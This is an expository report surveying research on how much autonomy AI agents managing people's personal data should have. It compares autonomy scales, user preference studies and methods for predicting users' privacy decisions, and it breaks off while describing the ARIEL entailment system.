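# Degrees of autonomy for AI agents that manage personal data

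## What privacy agents do and the three degrees of autonomy

A privacy agent is an AI agent that makes, prepares or carries out decisions about a person's data on that person's behalf. The data may be spread across many accounts and include old posts, photographs, email, a calendar and a shopping app's search history. Some agents only point out a risk and leave the rest to the user. Others rewrite a message before it is sent, or delete old material on their own. An agent's degree of autonomy is the share of this work it does without its user, and whoever builds or installs the agent has to choose that degree.

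*From Fragmentation to Integration* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes a typical case. Peter posted many pictures online as a teenager. He has since become more careful and wants less of his past to be public. Someone in his position has thousands of posts, including hundreds of tagged photographs, on several platforms with different settings menus. Doing the job by hand means opening every post and deciding again whether it should be there. An agent with access to the accounts could list the posts that reveal where he lives. It could also prepare the changes and wait for his approval, or hide whatever no longer fits his wishes on its own.

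### What an agent reads and what it can do

The term "AI agent" has no standard definition, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's wording makes independence part of the definition, so software that only advised Peter would not be an agent. A looser definition suits the subject better. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models, operates within an environment and takes actions there, and it leaves open how independently the agent acts. The agent acts through tools, meaning other software it can call on, such as a web browser or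 an email program.

The agent has to read a good deal about Peter to be useful to him. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which the user connects the agent to applications such as Gmail and the note-taking program Notion, and the agent draws on their current contents. Older research systems, called personal privacy assistants, often used less information. These assistants notify users about data collection, recommend choices or decide for them. *SoK* (Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner, 2025) reviewed 39 papers on personal privacy assistants that use AI. The systems drew on the time and place of a request, the type of data, the name of the app, the user's answers to questions about privacy, the user's past decisions and, in some cases, the content itself. Past decisions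 show what a person did and not just what the person claims to want, but they can also create a feedback loop in which the assistant keeps repeating the same choices.

An agent's possible actions range from harmless to irreversible. It can warn that a photograph shows a house number, blur the number, publish the photograph, restrict who can see it, or delete it. It can also answer requests for data, such as an app's request for the phone's location.

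These actions differ in whether anyone has to respect them. Morel and colleagues separate permissions, which the phone's operating system should enforce, from preferences, which only express a wish. Sharing settings fall somewhere in between. If Peter's agent limits a post to close friends, neither of them can look inside the platform to check that it keeps to the limit, so the agent can do its task correctly and still fail to protect him.

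### Earlier proposals

The idea of such an agent is older than language models. In April 1999, the privacy regulators of Ontario and the Netherlands published a joint study of programs that act for their users without direct input or supervision. *Intelligent Software Agents* (Borking, van Eck and Siepel, 1999) gives the example of Bruce, the digital assistant of a woman named Hava. Bruce reads her mail and arranges her meetings. When it learns that a friend of hers is free that evening, it buys two tickets to *Braveheart* with her credit card. Hava finds the film too violent, so Bruce has to try to resell the tickets, and it records her dislike for next time.

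That mistake does little harm, since someone else can use the tickets. Disclosing one of Hava's illnesses to the ticket agency would have been more serious. Borking and colleagues worried about the profile behind the service. To choose films and restaurants for Hava, the agent must know her habits, friends and finances, and if she rents the agent from a company, the company may get the profile too. They also saw that the same technology could protect privacy, and proposed a special privacy agent that would exercise its user's legal rights. One of their safeguards was a limit on autonomy. The agent would carry out a fixed range of activities freely and flag any other request for the user to examine.

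A more modest idea, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), got further and became a published web standard in 2002. It let a website state its data practices in a form that software could read. Users stated their preferences in the same way, and a program compared the two. *Automating privacy decisions* (Morel and Fischer-Hübner, 2023) mentions one such program, Privacy Bird, which put a bird in the browser's title bar. The bird's colour, shape and sound indicated whether the site's policy matched the user's preferences, conflicted with them, or was missing in a form the program could read. The user still had to decide whether to stay on the site.

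P3P was little used, partly because, according to Morel and Fischer-Hübner, it relied on sites to write and host machine-readable policies. A user's stated preference also did not oblige a site to do anything. Present-day agents don't need sites to provide such policies, because they can operate a website's ordinary menus and buttons much as a person would. But they still can't make a platform honor the user's choice, since the platform holds the data after the agent has pressed the button.

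### The three degrees

Xu and Li interviewed 12 people about their privacy troubles, then drew up nine concepts for agents that might help, as storyboards rather than working software. They sorted the concepts by how much the user stays involved.

A user-controlled tool gives the user suggestions and knowledge, but the user has to "take the final privacy management actions". One example is the Summary Bot, which would collect what a person has entered into all applications and present it at set intervals. Peter might learn from it that an album from his school years is still public, but he would have to hide the album himself.

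A half-autonomous agent carries out the task under the user's supervision, "requiring user confirmation for key decisions". Xu and Li put the Auto Redactor in this category. It is a concept for an agent that helps edit text and obscure parts of pictures on all platforms.

A fully autonomous agent "completes privacy management tasks without requiring user supervision". For example, the History Sweeper would delete a person's input history at an interval they set once, at the start. Nobody checks the individual deletions after that.

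The definitions depend on who takes or confirms the last step, so they are easy to apply in clear cases. But they don't specify which decisions are "key", and almost everything about a half-autonomous agent depends on that. They also need some care when an agent consults its user about something other than the action itself. In Peter's storyboard, a Dynamic Privacy Preference Agent occasionally asks whether his views have changed and then adjusts the data he has already shared. Xu and Li class it as fully autonomous, which fits their definition because Peter updates his preferences but does not approve the resulting changes. The Digital Identity Manager is harder to place. It is classed as half-autonomous, but in its short description it presents the user's public account information and suggests ways to stay anonymous, which sounds more like advice. To tell how much an agent does, one has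 to look beyond its label to what happens just before a post changes or disappears.

### Before and after sharing

The nine concepts also differ in timing. Pre-sharing tools, such as the Auto Redactor, identify risks before a person discloses something, while post-sharing tools, such as the History Sweeper, help manage data that is already shared. Xu and Li have at least one concept for each of the six combinations of timing and autonomy. The Post Central Manager, for example, is a fully autonomous pre-sharing tool that learns how a user likes to distribute content and automates the process.

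Some harms can only be prevented. Several of the people interviewed noticed a risk only after a stranger or a ride-share driver had turned up at their home, which no deletion could undo. But a tool that checks a post when it is posted cannot account for what its author will want ten years later. One participant signed up to social media at 13 and now hardly posts at all, and a check back then would have applied the wishes they had at that age. Agreeing carefully to share data also does not guarantee that it will be used properly later. Post-sharing tools are meant for these cases, and the survey participants' three favourite concepts were all of this kind.

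"Shared" content can mean content that someone has already disclosed or content that involves several people, such as a group photograph or a chat. The terms "pre-sharing" and "post-sharing" refer only to disclosure. A tagged holiday picture on Peter's page is shared in both senses, and deleting it may suit Peter but annoy the friend standing next to him. An unsent group photograph is shared only in the second sense, and a personal diary entry on a public blog is shared only in the first.

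### The same agent on other scales

Other researchers have graded such software too, and their scales do not line up neatly with Xu and Li's.

In 2020 Jessica Colnago and colleagues interviewed 17 people about assistants for the Internet of Things, meaning everyday devices with sensors and a network connection. *Personalized Privacy Assistants for Big Data & the Internet of Things* (2021), Carnegie Mellon University's final report on the larger project, distinguishes three designs of increasing autonomy. A notification assistant tells the user about data requests and lets them control these requests, a recommendation assistant suggests an answer to each request, and an "auto" assistant decides for the user. *Decide Yourself or Delegate* (Marky, Stöver and colleagues, 2024) used the same three levels of autonomy in a study with 1,126 participants.

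Morel and Fischer-Hübner divided privacy decisions into manual, semi-automated and fully automated ones to study which kinds of automation are lawful in Europe. In semi-automated decisions, software may prompt the user for a decision or recommend one, but nothing happens until the user explicitly acts.

Feng and colleagues look at the matter from the user's side and define five levels by the role that is left for the person:

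- As an operator (level 1), the user runs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator (level 2) shares the planning and the work with the agent.
- A consultant (level 3) gives direction and feedback while the agent leads.
- The approver (level 4) hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs a signature for something consequential.
- The observer (level 5) can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

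Zhang and colleagues built three versions of an agent that speaks for its user in a group chat. The "no autonomy" version drafts each message and waits for the user to approve or edit it. The "risk-contingent autonomy" version sends messages by itself unless it detects potentially sensitive information, in which case it asks the user first. The "full autonomy" version sends every message itself, and the user can only watch.

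The table shows where five kinds of agent fall on these scales. If a design doesn't fit a scale exactly, the entry is the nearest position or a dash.

| What the agent does | Xu and Li | Colnago and colleagues | Morel and Fischer-Hübner | Feng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informs; the user acts | User-controlled | Notification | Manual or semi-automated | Operator | – |
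| Recommends; the user acts | User-controlled | Recommendation | Semi-automated | Operator | – |
| Prepares every action and waits for approval | Half-autonomous | – | Semi-automated | Operator (nearest) | No autonomy |
| Acts, but asks in case of risk or doubt | Half-autonomous | – | Fully automated | Approver | Risk-contingent autonomy |
| Acts without asking | Fully autonomous | Auto | Fully automated | Observer (nearest) | Full autonomy |

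Readers are most likely to misunderstand the third row. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent has "no autonomy" if it writes a message and waits for permission to send it. Xu and Li would call the same agent half-autonomous, since the software does the task and the user confirms. A reader who took "no autonomy" to mean a tool that only advises would misread the experiment, which compares two half-autonomous agents. The "no autonomy" agent always asks for permission, and the "risk-contingent autonomy" agent sometimes does. The difference is large for Peter, because the first would send him an approval request for every post it proposed to change, and the second only for the doubtful ones.

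The scales also disagree about the fourth row. Morel and Fischer-Hübner count as fully automated a phone system that learns from its user's past decisions, grants or denies apps' requests accordingly, and prompts the user only when its prediction is uncertain. By Xu and Li's definition, that system could count as half-autonomous if the uncertain cases are also the key ones. They may not be, because a system can make a confident prediction and still disclose something very sensitive. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trigger for asking the user was risk rather than uncertainty. A second language model listed potentially sensitive items and checked each message against the list. With either trigger, software determines when to ask the user, so the user isn't asked about cases the software fails to detect.

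The scales agree on the word "full" for their highest level but differ slightly on what it requires. At Feng and colleagues' level 5, the user is an observer who can neither give input nor change the agent's course. Xu and Li require only that the agent can finish without supervision. Their Dynamic Privacy Preference Agent is fully autonomous on their own scale, but it would not reach level 5 because it takes regular input from Peter. Recommendations cause less trouble, but the scales also classify them differently. Xu and Li call them user-controlled because the user acts, while Morel and Fischer-Hübner call them semi-automated because software has done part of the decision-making.

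The rest of this report uses Xu and Li's definitions of the three degrees of autonomy. Risk-contingent autonomy is a half-autonomous design in which the agent acts alone unless it detects a possible privacy risk, in which case it asks the user.

### Autonomy, capability and access

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. They argue that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is at any given level of skill. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step.

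The nine privacy concepts show that an agent's autonomy can differ from the amount of judgement its task requires. The History Sweeper is fully autonomous but needs little judgement, because it deletes on a schedule. The Contextual Strategy Bot has the much harder task of weighing the sensitivity of the content, the platform and the audience, yet it only makes a suggestion. Capability matters in deciding how much autonomy would be wise, but it does not determine the answer. A high benchmark score is not evidence that an agent asks its user at the right moments.

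An agent's autonomy is separate from the range of things it can do. Feng and colleagues give the example of a program that runs all day in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator. It is highly autonomous but can do almost nothing. An agent with many tools may stop for feedback at every turn. Feng and colleagues call the range of possible intentional action "agency", but other papers use the word differently. Borking and colleagues used it for the ability to interact with data, services and other agents, and plotted it on a separate axis from intelligence. Xu and Li use "user agency" to mean the say that the person keeps.

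Access to data should have its own setting for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues varied it independently of autonomy. Their 450 participants supplied real personal information, including items they did not want the others in the chat to know. A third of them got an agent that could read everything, another third got one that could read only what they had not marked as off limits, and the rest got one that knew nothing about them. Each third was split across the three versions of autonomy, which made nine groups of about 50. Participants were most concerned about their privacy when the agent could read everything, whatever its level of autonomy.

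An agent cannot leak a marked item it has never seen, even if it sends every message unsupervised. Once it has seen the item, preventing a leak depends on a person or a detector catching it before it is sent. A fully autonomous agent with narrow access may therefore expose its user to less risk than a half-autonomous one that can read the whole mailbox. For this reason, a description of an agent's autonomy is of limited use without a list of what the agent can read.

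### When a disclosure is appropriate

The degree of autonomy determines who decides, but not what the right decision is. Classifying information as "public" or "private" is too crude for most of what people share. A widely used alternative is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the context in which it takes place. Five parameters describe the flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the conditions under which it passes from sender to recipient.

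One of Xu and Li's interviewees gave a good example without using the theory. She had an account under her real name on Strava, an app for recording runs. Here she is both sender and subject, the recipients are other users of the app, the information is her name and exercise record, and the condition is roughly that people use it to follow each other's training. She also used a dating app, where she had not given her full name, and she worried that someone there could search for her and find the Strava account. The information would be the same, but the change in recipient and conditions would be enough to turn her exercise record into a way of tracking her down.

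Neither app's settings cover that flow, because it crosses from one app to the other. An agent that can see both accounts might notice it, which is a large part of the case for having one. But the agent may not know all the parameters. It can usually identify the type of information from the content, while the conditions under which it was shared are harder to determine. If a friend told Peter something in confidence, the promise may not appear in any message.

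A person's wishes can also differ from the norm. Medical details normally stay between patient and doctor, but a patient may want to write about an illness in public, and an agent that enforced the norm would get in the way. Zhang and colleagues based their restricted-access agent on a rival conception, privacy as control, in which individuals decide what to disclose and to whom. This makes the person the authority, but the agent has to ask for their boundaries in advance. Participants in the experiment filled in a short survey about one conversation, but Peter would have to set boundaries for thousands of posts, or let the agent infer them from the few he has set.

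## What users say they want to delegate

Before Xu and Li drew up their nine concepts, they asked 12 people how they already protected their privacy. The participants were US adults who worried about what they typed, posted or uploaded in different apps. In 45-minute interviews, they went through the apps that concerned them most and looked at what they had shared. Some were shocked by what they found, including a woman who came across all her previous addresses, even places she had forgotten living in. The interviewers left AI agents out of the conversation because few people had used one and mentioning them might have narrowed the answers.

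Xu and Li sorted the complaints into nine problems. Four came from using many apps: people couldn't see where their data went, couldn't compare the risks of different apps, were easier to identify than they had thought, and found that privacy controls differed from app to app. Three developed over time: people had too many accounts to keep track of, their wishes had changed, and their old data never went away. The last two involved other people. Participants wanted to protect friends and children who appeared in their posts, and to choose an audience more precisely than "friends" or "public".

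The participants dealt with all this by hand. Two deliberately sent pictures whose time and place didn't match, so that nobody could tell where they were at that moment. A mother photographed her child from behind. Another participant had more or less given up, having already told ChatGPT so much that there seemed little point in hesitating now. These accounts show how much tedious work an agent might take over, but not how common the problems are, because Xu and Li chose these 12 people for being worried.

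### How 116 people ranked the nine concepts

Xu and Li turned each concept into a five-picture storyboard that introduced a character, a problem and a tool, then showed what the user does and how the story ends. After removing poor responses, they had 116 US participants. Each participant rated three randomly chosen storyboards separately and then ranked them, so each concept appeared in about 39 rankings.

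| Rank | Concept | What it would do | Timing | Degree of autonomy | Median effectiveness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digital Identity Manager | Notices where the user's account details appear and suggests more anonymous ones | Post-sharing | Half-autonomous | 4 |
| 2 | Dynamic Privacy Preference Agent | Adjusts shared data when the user's wishes change | Post-sharing | Fully autonomous | 4 |
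| 3 | History Sweeper | Deletes old input on a schedule | Post-sharing | Fully autonomous | 4 |
| 4 | Post Central Manager | Sends each post to the right people on the right platform | Pre-sharing | Fully autonomous | 4 |
| 5 | Summary Bot | Lists what the user has entered in all apps | Post-sharing | User-controlled | 3 |
| 6 | Contextual Strategy Bot | Suggests settings that suit the content, platform and audience | Pre-sharing | User-controlled | 3 |
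| 7 | App Dictionary | Explains what an app does with data | Pre-sharing | User-controlled | 4 |
| 8 | Auto Redactor | Edits text and obscures parts of pictures | Pre-sharing | Half-autonomous | 4 |
| 9 | Simulated Privacy Community | Simulates other people's privacy preferences and applies them | Pre-sharing | Half-autonomous | 4 |

Nobody ranked all nine concepts, so Xu and Li combined the short rankings with a statistical method called the Plackett-Luce model. It gives each concept a positive number, its "worth", and treats a ranking as a series of picks. The chance that a concept is picked first equals its worth divided by the total worth of the concepts on offer. The winner then drops out, and the same rule applies to those that are left. For two concepts *i* and *j*, the chance that *i* ranks higher is

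*P*(*i* above *j*) = *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ).

The Digital Identity Manager had an 80% chance of ranking above the Simulated Privacy Community. That corresponds to a worth ratio of 4 to 1, since 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The second- and third-place concepts each had a 75% chance of ranking above the same concept, a ratio of 3 to 1.

The 80% figure compares the first concept with the last. By the same numbers, the Digital Identity Manager would rank above the runner-up only about 57% of the time (4 / (4 + 3) ≈ 0.57). With about 39 rankings per concept, another sample of participants could easily put the top few in a different order.

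### Autonomy or timing?

The three highest-ranked concepts were all post-sharing tools with half or full autonomy, as Xu and Li stress. In *Vision*, the slides for a conference talk, Xu and Li (2026) shortened this to a preference for "post-sharing and automated solutions". But the ranking does not show that users favor half-autonomous agents in general, because the other two half-autonomous concepts came 8th and 9th, behind every tool that only advises.

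Fully autonomous concepts ranked higher on average than the others. They took places 2 to 4, an average rank of 3, while the user-controlled and half-autonomous concepts both averaged 6. Whether a tool works before or after the user shares data separates the list at least as clearly. Post-sharing tools came 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 5th, an average of 2.75, while pre-sharing tools averaged 6.8.

Some evidence suggests that full autonomy helped regardless of timing. Among the post-sharing tools, both fully autonomous ones did better than the user-controlled Summary Bot. Among the pre-sharing tools, the Post Central Manager did better than the other four. But each concept came in only one degree of autonomy, and the concepts do very different jobs. Nobody compared a History Sweeper that deletes on its own with one that shows a list and waits, so participants may simply have liked the idea of getting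 rid of old data.

The doubt about the Digital Identity Manager's label matters more because the concept ranked first. In its storyboard, Carl learns that his username has turned up on another site. The agent "suggests" a new username and profile picture, and he can "accept or modify" the changes. If Carl has to make the changes himself, the concept belongs with the user-controlled tools, which would then hold places 1, 5, 6 and 7, while half-autonomous tools would hold only the bottom two. The Auto Redactor's label is also doubtful, because the tool edits Rachel's messages and pictures automatically and lets her adjust the result if she needs to. That is closer to an agent that acts alone and can be corrected afterwards than to one that waits for confirmation.

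In their comments, participants said they expected automation to save them time and worry, and several thought AI would be more accurate than they were. However, the survey had told them to "assume that all are technically feasible", so some of that confidence came from the instructions. One person feared that a summary would leave out important words, and another pointed out that a break-in would expose everything at once. A third thought that full control over someone's posts was too much power for one app.

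Participants ranked the tools by how effectively each would address their privacy needs, which is a different question from whether they would give one their passwords. The printed question also mentions needs "in your smart home", although the storyboards were about phone apps.

### What happens when the requests pile up

Marky and colleagues came closer to isolating autonomy by comparing notifying, recommending and deciding versions of one assistant that handles data requests from devices such as cameras and presence sensors. The 1,126 participants first ranked the versions without any particular situation in mind. The recommending version came first for 41% of them, the notifying version for 35% and the deciding version for about 23%. The deciding version came last for 57.5%. People who objected to it most often said they wanted to make these decisions consciously themselves.

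Participants then ranked the versions again in 18 scenarios, which combined two places (their own home or someone else's), three kinds of data (video, audio and biometric data; consumer behaviour; and whether anyone was in the room) and three daily request volumes. They also said whether they would allow each kind of collection.

| Requests a day | Put the deciding assistant first | Deciding or recommending assistant, over the full rankings | Collection allowed |
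|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | 23.3% | Recommending preferred | – |
| 5 | About a third | Recommending preferred | 45.7% |
| 25 | 49.4% | No detectable difference | 41.7% |
| 100 | 61.4% | Deciding preferred | 36.6% |

The shift is large, but the paper's abstract overstates it. According to the abstract, participants "exclusively preferred fully autonomous" assistants once there was more than one decision an hour. At 25 requests a day (one or two an hour), half of them still ranked another version first, and the full rankings show no significant difference between the deciding and recommending assistants (p = .939). Even at 100 requests, almost four in ten didn't rank the deciding assistant first. "Exclusively" makes more sense for groups than for individuals. Marky and colleagues sorted participants into privacy profiles and list five scenarios in which every profile favoured the deciding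 assistant. A designer who relied on the abstract might remove the option of being asked, against the wishes of a large minority.

People who faced more requests were readier to hand over the decision, but they also wanted to refuse more of them, as the last column of the table shows. If an agent took over at 100 requests a day but answered as its user would have at five a day, it might therefore approve too many.

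The kind of data had no significant effect on which assistant people wanted, but it strongly affected whether they wanted to allow the collection. They allowed 24.8% of biometric collection and about 45% of the collection of other kinds of data. One possible explanation is that a firm "no" is easy to delegate, because an assistant has little to ask someone who never wants a camera to record their face.

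In someone else's household, participants preferred the recommending assistant to the deciding one, but at home they had no clear preference. Marky and colleagues nevertheless advise against deciding assistants in the user's own home, arguing that home is more private. This advice fits poorly with their results, since participants allowed more data collection at home and most profiles favoured the deciding assistant there once requests reached 25 a day.

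#### Differences by knowledge and motivation

The profiles came from a nine-item questionnaire on how much people knew about protecting their privacy and how motivated they were to do it. Participants with high knowledge and at least medium motivation preferred plain notifications at five requests a day. Some disliked recommendations because the assistant would need data about them or might influence their decisions. At 25 requests a day, this group too moved towards an assistant that decides for them.

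People with high knowledge but low motivation wanted the assistant to decide in almost every scenario, as did those with little of either, so knowledge alone did not make people want control. People with medium knowledge and without high motivation mostly liked recommendations when requests were few, but at home they leaned towards letting the assistant decide even then. Participants with little knowledge but high motivation tended to stay involved, though there were only 15 of them.

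#### The option nobody could choose

None of the three versions was partly autonomous, so at 100 requests a day users had to choose between answering 100 questions and answering none. Some of the 61.4% might have preferred an agent that settled 95 requests and asked about the other five.

Small changes to the less autonomous versions could also have altered the result. One participant asked what would happen to unanswered requests and said notifications would be more attractive if the assistant automatically refused those requests. Marky and colleagues suggest a "remember me" function that stores an answer and reuses it, so the person would make each kind of decision only once.

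### Control and effort

People's general wish for control is consistent with the choices they make when flooded with requests. In the 17 interviews reported in *Informing the Design of a Personalized Privacy Assistant* (Colnago et al., 2020), participants weighed their desire for control against their fear of cognitive overload, meaning more decisions than they could properly think about.

If each answer takes 15 seconds, five requests a day take a little more than a minute, and 100 take 25 minutes. At the same speed, Peter would need twelve and a half hours to check 3,000 old posts. He may want control over every post but not want to spend that much time checking them.

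This may also explain part of Xu and Li's ranking. Post-sharing tools deal with years of accumulated data, while pre-sharing tools often deal with one message or picture at a time, so what looks like an effect of timing may partly be an effect of the number of decisions. The Summary Bot's fifth place fits this explanation, since the user still has to act on everything it lists.

Stöver, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Users Imagine Their Personal Privacy Assistant*, asked 636 people in Germany to design an assistant for phone app permissions. Participants set the amount of automation on a slider from 1, where the assistant involves them in every decision, to 101, where it works unnoticed in the background. The average was 54, but that setting would have suited few of them because the answers clustered on both sides of it. Values below 51 were chosen by 277 people, with an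 average of about 24, while 344 chose higher values, with an average of about 79.

Those who wanted more automation were on average less concerned about privacy and less interested in technology. But Stöver and colleagues could predict only a little of the difference from age, knowledge, motivation, privacy concern and interest in technology together, so a developer who knows all this about a new user still has to ask how much they want to delegate. This division also matters when reading Xu and Li's ranking. The Plackett-Luce model gives each concept a single worth for all users, so a concept that half of them love and half reject can rank in the middle.

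Other research supports the idea that users fall into groups, though the groups don't necessarily differ in how much autonomy they want an agent to have. Romare, Karegar and Fischer-Hübner (2025), in *Towards Usable Privacy Management for IoT TAPs*, studied platforms that link devices and online services through "if this, then that" rules. They told 301 participants about the privacy risks and found a basic, a medium and a high privacy group. Six questions can place a new user in one of these groups, and software could then suggest suitable settings or assign them semi-automatically. An agent could use the user's group as a starting point for deciding what to share, but not for deciding when to ask the user.

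Stöver and colleagues found some evidence about when an assistant should ask the user in 12 longer interviews. Participants tended to want more automation for recurring decisions and when they were short of time, for example while downloading an app on the go. They wanted more involvement in important decisions and while the assistant was learning their preferences. The same person could therefore want high and low autonomy on the same day, which a single slider cannot represent.

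Many users wanted to be kept informed even when they delegated the work. In the larger survey, 72.4% definitely wanted the assistant to notify them when an app accessed sensitive information, and 70.2% definitely wanted it to choose privacy settings for them, so many people must have wanted both.

### Research on general-purpose agents

Recent studies of agents for everyday tasks suggest something similar. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had already used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks from nine areas of life, and each person judged one task from each area. Participants were more willing to automate communication and travel than tasks involving physical health, mental health and professional matters. In open answers, many described and favoured what Wheeler and colleagues call "bounded autonomy", in which AI does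 much of the work and a person stays involved or makes the final decision. This is close to a half-autonomous agent.

Privacy concern differed considerably between the areas, but it didn't predict how much automation people wanted once the analysis accounted for other factors, such as trust in the agent and expected savings. Privacy may still matter to them, because someone who worries about their data may trust the agent less, and that effect would then appear in the analysis as an effect of trust. Most of the tasks also weren't privacy decisions, and letting an agent book a flight is different from letting it decide who may see the booking.

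All these participants were imagining an agent, but the 20 computer science students in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) used a real one, the open-source program OpenClaw. OpenClaw looked up a payment deadline, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule and checked whether an assignment was ready to submit. The students rated the agent after each task on scales from 1 to 5.

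Students trusted the agent least with the email (3.10) and most wanted it to ask before acting on that task (4.65). They didn't react this way to having it check the assignment, which had higher stakes but a result they could verify. Pochampally and colleagues think the email was different because it can't be taken back and another person sees it. That explanation is plausible for privacy too, where many actions are irreversible, visible to others, or both. But the email was the only task in which the agent did something with both features, so the experiment can't separate their effect from other possible causes, such as nervousness about writing to a professor.

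Some students regretted letting the agent act even though they rated its work as successful. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", where the agent does what the user asked but takes a step the user would have wanted to approve. Sending a good email without first showing the user a preview could cause it.

This also helps explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Wheeler and colleagues found that people were fairly willing to automate communication, while the students wanted to approve an email. "Communication" includes both drafting and sending, and someone may be happy to delegate drafting but not sending. Deletion by the History Sweeper can be just as final as sending, yet participants ranked the concept third after seeing a storyboard in which John's data disappears exactly as he wishes. It is unknown whether they would feel the same after watching an agent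 empty a real account.

### What stated preferences cannot show

The way researchers introduce an agent can influence users' answers. Xu and Li asked people to assume that everything worked. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) instead primed participants to think about privacy before they decided which data an agent could use, so that their choices would be closer to those of someone training a real assistant. In five of the 20 permission questions, the agent also requested data it did not need, so participants had to consider that it could be wrong or manipulated. Xu and Li's storyboards never showed such an agent. Neither study shows what people would choose without any preparation.

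People who sincerely want to approve every disclosure an agent makes may still press "yes" without reading. Those who choose full autonomy may not have thought about how they would discover a wrong deletion. To find out, researchers have to watch people use a working agent, as Zhang and colleagues did in their 450-person group-chat experiment.

People's wishes may also conflict with each other. Many of Stöver and colleagues' participants wanted a highly automated assistant, but their average willingness to let it use information from their social media profiles was only 2.70 on a seven-point scale. Only 7.1% wanted it to learn their preferences automatically, while 33.8% wanted it to ask them questions. Some interviewees explained that their past behaviour did not reflect what they really wanted. An agent for Peter would have to read his old posts to do its job, so he could not have full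 automation and also keep the agent out of his profile.

The samples limit the conclusions further. Marky and colleagues' participants were 27 years old on average and mostly men, and Stöver and colleagues surveyed only people in Germany. Preferences may also change with use. Stöver and colleagues' interviewees said they would accept more automation once the assistant had learned what they wanted, but all of these surveys and experiments were too short to test that. Testing it would require a study lasting weeks or months, with real accounts and an agent that sometimes makes mistakes.

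## Testing whether an agent can predict a user's privacy decisions

An agent that asks Peter about every post saves him little time, but one that never asks has to predict what he would have answered. An agent that asks about only some posts has to do this too, and must also recognise when its prediction is weak so that it can leave the decision to him. It therefore makes sense to measure how well an agent predicts its user's decisions before giving it more autonomy.

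An agent can mispredict a user's decision in two ways. It can release something the user would have refused to share (wrongful sharing), or withhold something the user would have released (wrongful refusal). The user can usually undo a wrongful refusal but not wrongful sharing, so a developer deciding when the agent should ask needs to count the two errors separately.

### Norms, similar users and past decisions

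An agent without information about its user can fall back on general social norms, which language models learn from their training text. These norms are a fair guide to what most people would say. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) collected 14,682 decisions from 307 smartphone users about whether to give apps access to things like the camera or their contacts. Without information about the individual users, six language models matched the majority's choice on 75% to 86% of the 111 tasks.

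Individual users' decisions were harder to predict. GPT-4o's generic answers matched them 66.5% of the time. For Mistral Medium 3, agreement ranged from 27% to 91% across users. No general rule could have done much better, because people disagreed with each other. More than three quarters of participants agreed in only four of the 15 scenarios without a clearly right answer.

The agent can also find people whose answers so far match Peter's and assume that he will keep agreeing with them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tested this method, called collaborative filtering, on 7,563 decisions by 181 people, and the method predicted 83.3% of them correctly. It suits kinds of data that people agree about. Participants' answers hardly varied for music listening history, but were almost evenly split for account credentials and employment details. The method also can't predict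 decisions about a kind of data that nobody in the group has been asked about.

The third source is the person's own past decisions. In the same experiment, a language model given each user's earlier answers and some facts about their background and attitudes was right 84.4% of the time. Combining it with collaborative filtering raised this only to 85.1%. The combined system's accuracy rose from 66.9% with no past decisions to 77.7% with answers from one to four earlier queries.

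These percentages look less impressive when compared with a program that approves every request. Participants had approved 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so that program would have been right 69.3% of the time, more often than the system with no history.

Users could instead describe their preferences in words. Participants in Groschupp and colleagues' study spent a median of about eight minutes writing a privacy statement. With these statements, GPT-4o's agreement with participants rose from 66.5% to 70.4%. The change for individual users ranged from an increase of 55 percentage points to a decrease of 33, so a developer can't assume that a written statement will help a particular person.

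### ARIEL: when an old decision settles a new one

A language model that sees sixty of Peter's past decisions can nearly always find some similarity on which to base a new one. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) presents ARIEL, a stricter system that looks for a past decision from which the new one logically follows and asks the user if it finds none.

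ARIEL first describes each request using the five parameters of contextual integrity. Suppose a bank wants part of the user's US Social Security number. The data type is "partial Social Security number", the subject is the user, the sender is the agent, the recipient is the bank, and the condition (the "transmission principle") is that the bank needs it to open a checking account. ARIEL stores past requests in the same form, each with the user's verdict of "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

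Before a new request arrives, a language model prepares four ranked lists, which Flemings and colleagues call ontologies. It ranks types of data by sensitivity, senders by their authority to share, recipients by how far the user trusts them, and conditions by how relevant and well protected the use is. It doesn't rank data subjects because the subject is always the user. The model bases the rankings on the user's decisions where it can, and otherwise on general norms. For example, if a user let their parents see something but refused the same request for friends, the model ranks parents as more trusted.

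When a request comes in, ARIEL picks out the past requests that differ from it in at most one parameter. A past decision to give a tax official the full number for a tax return would not count here, since the recipient and the purpose both differ from the bank's request. The language model then finds the two differing values on the relevant list, and a fixed rule takes over. An approval carries over to a new request that ranks as no riskier, and a refusal carries over to one that ranks as no less risky. If the bank and the purpose stay the same, the rule gives these results:

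| Past decision | New request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the full number | Partial number | Approve |
| Refused the partial number | Full number | Refuse |
| Approved the partial number | Full number | Nothing follows; ask the user |
| Refused the full number | Partial number | Nothing follows; ask the user |

When several past decisions apply but conflict, ARIEL takes a majority vote and escalates ties. Flemings and colleagues mention a more cautious variant that would escalate every such conflict.

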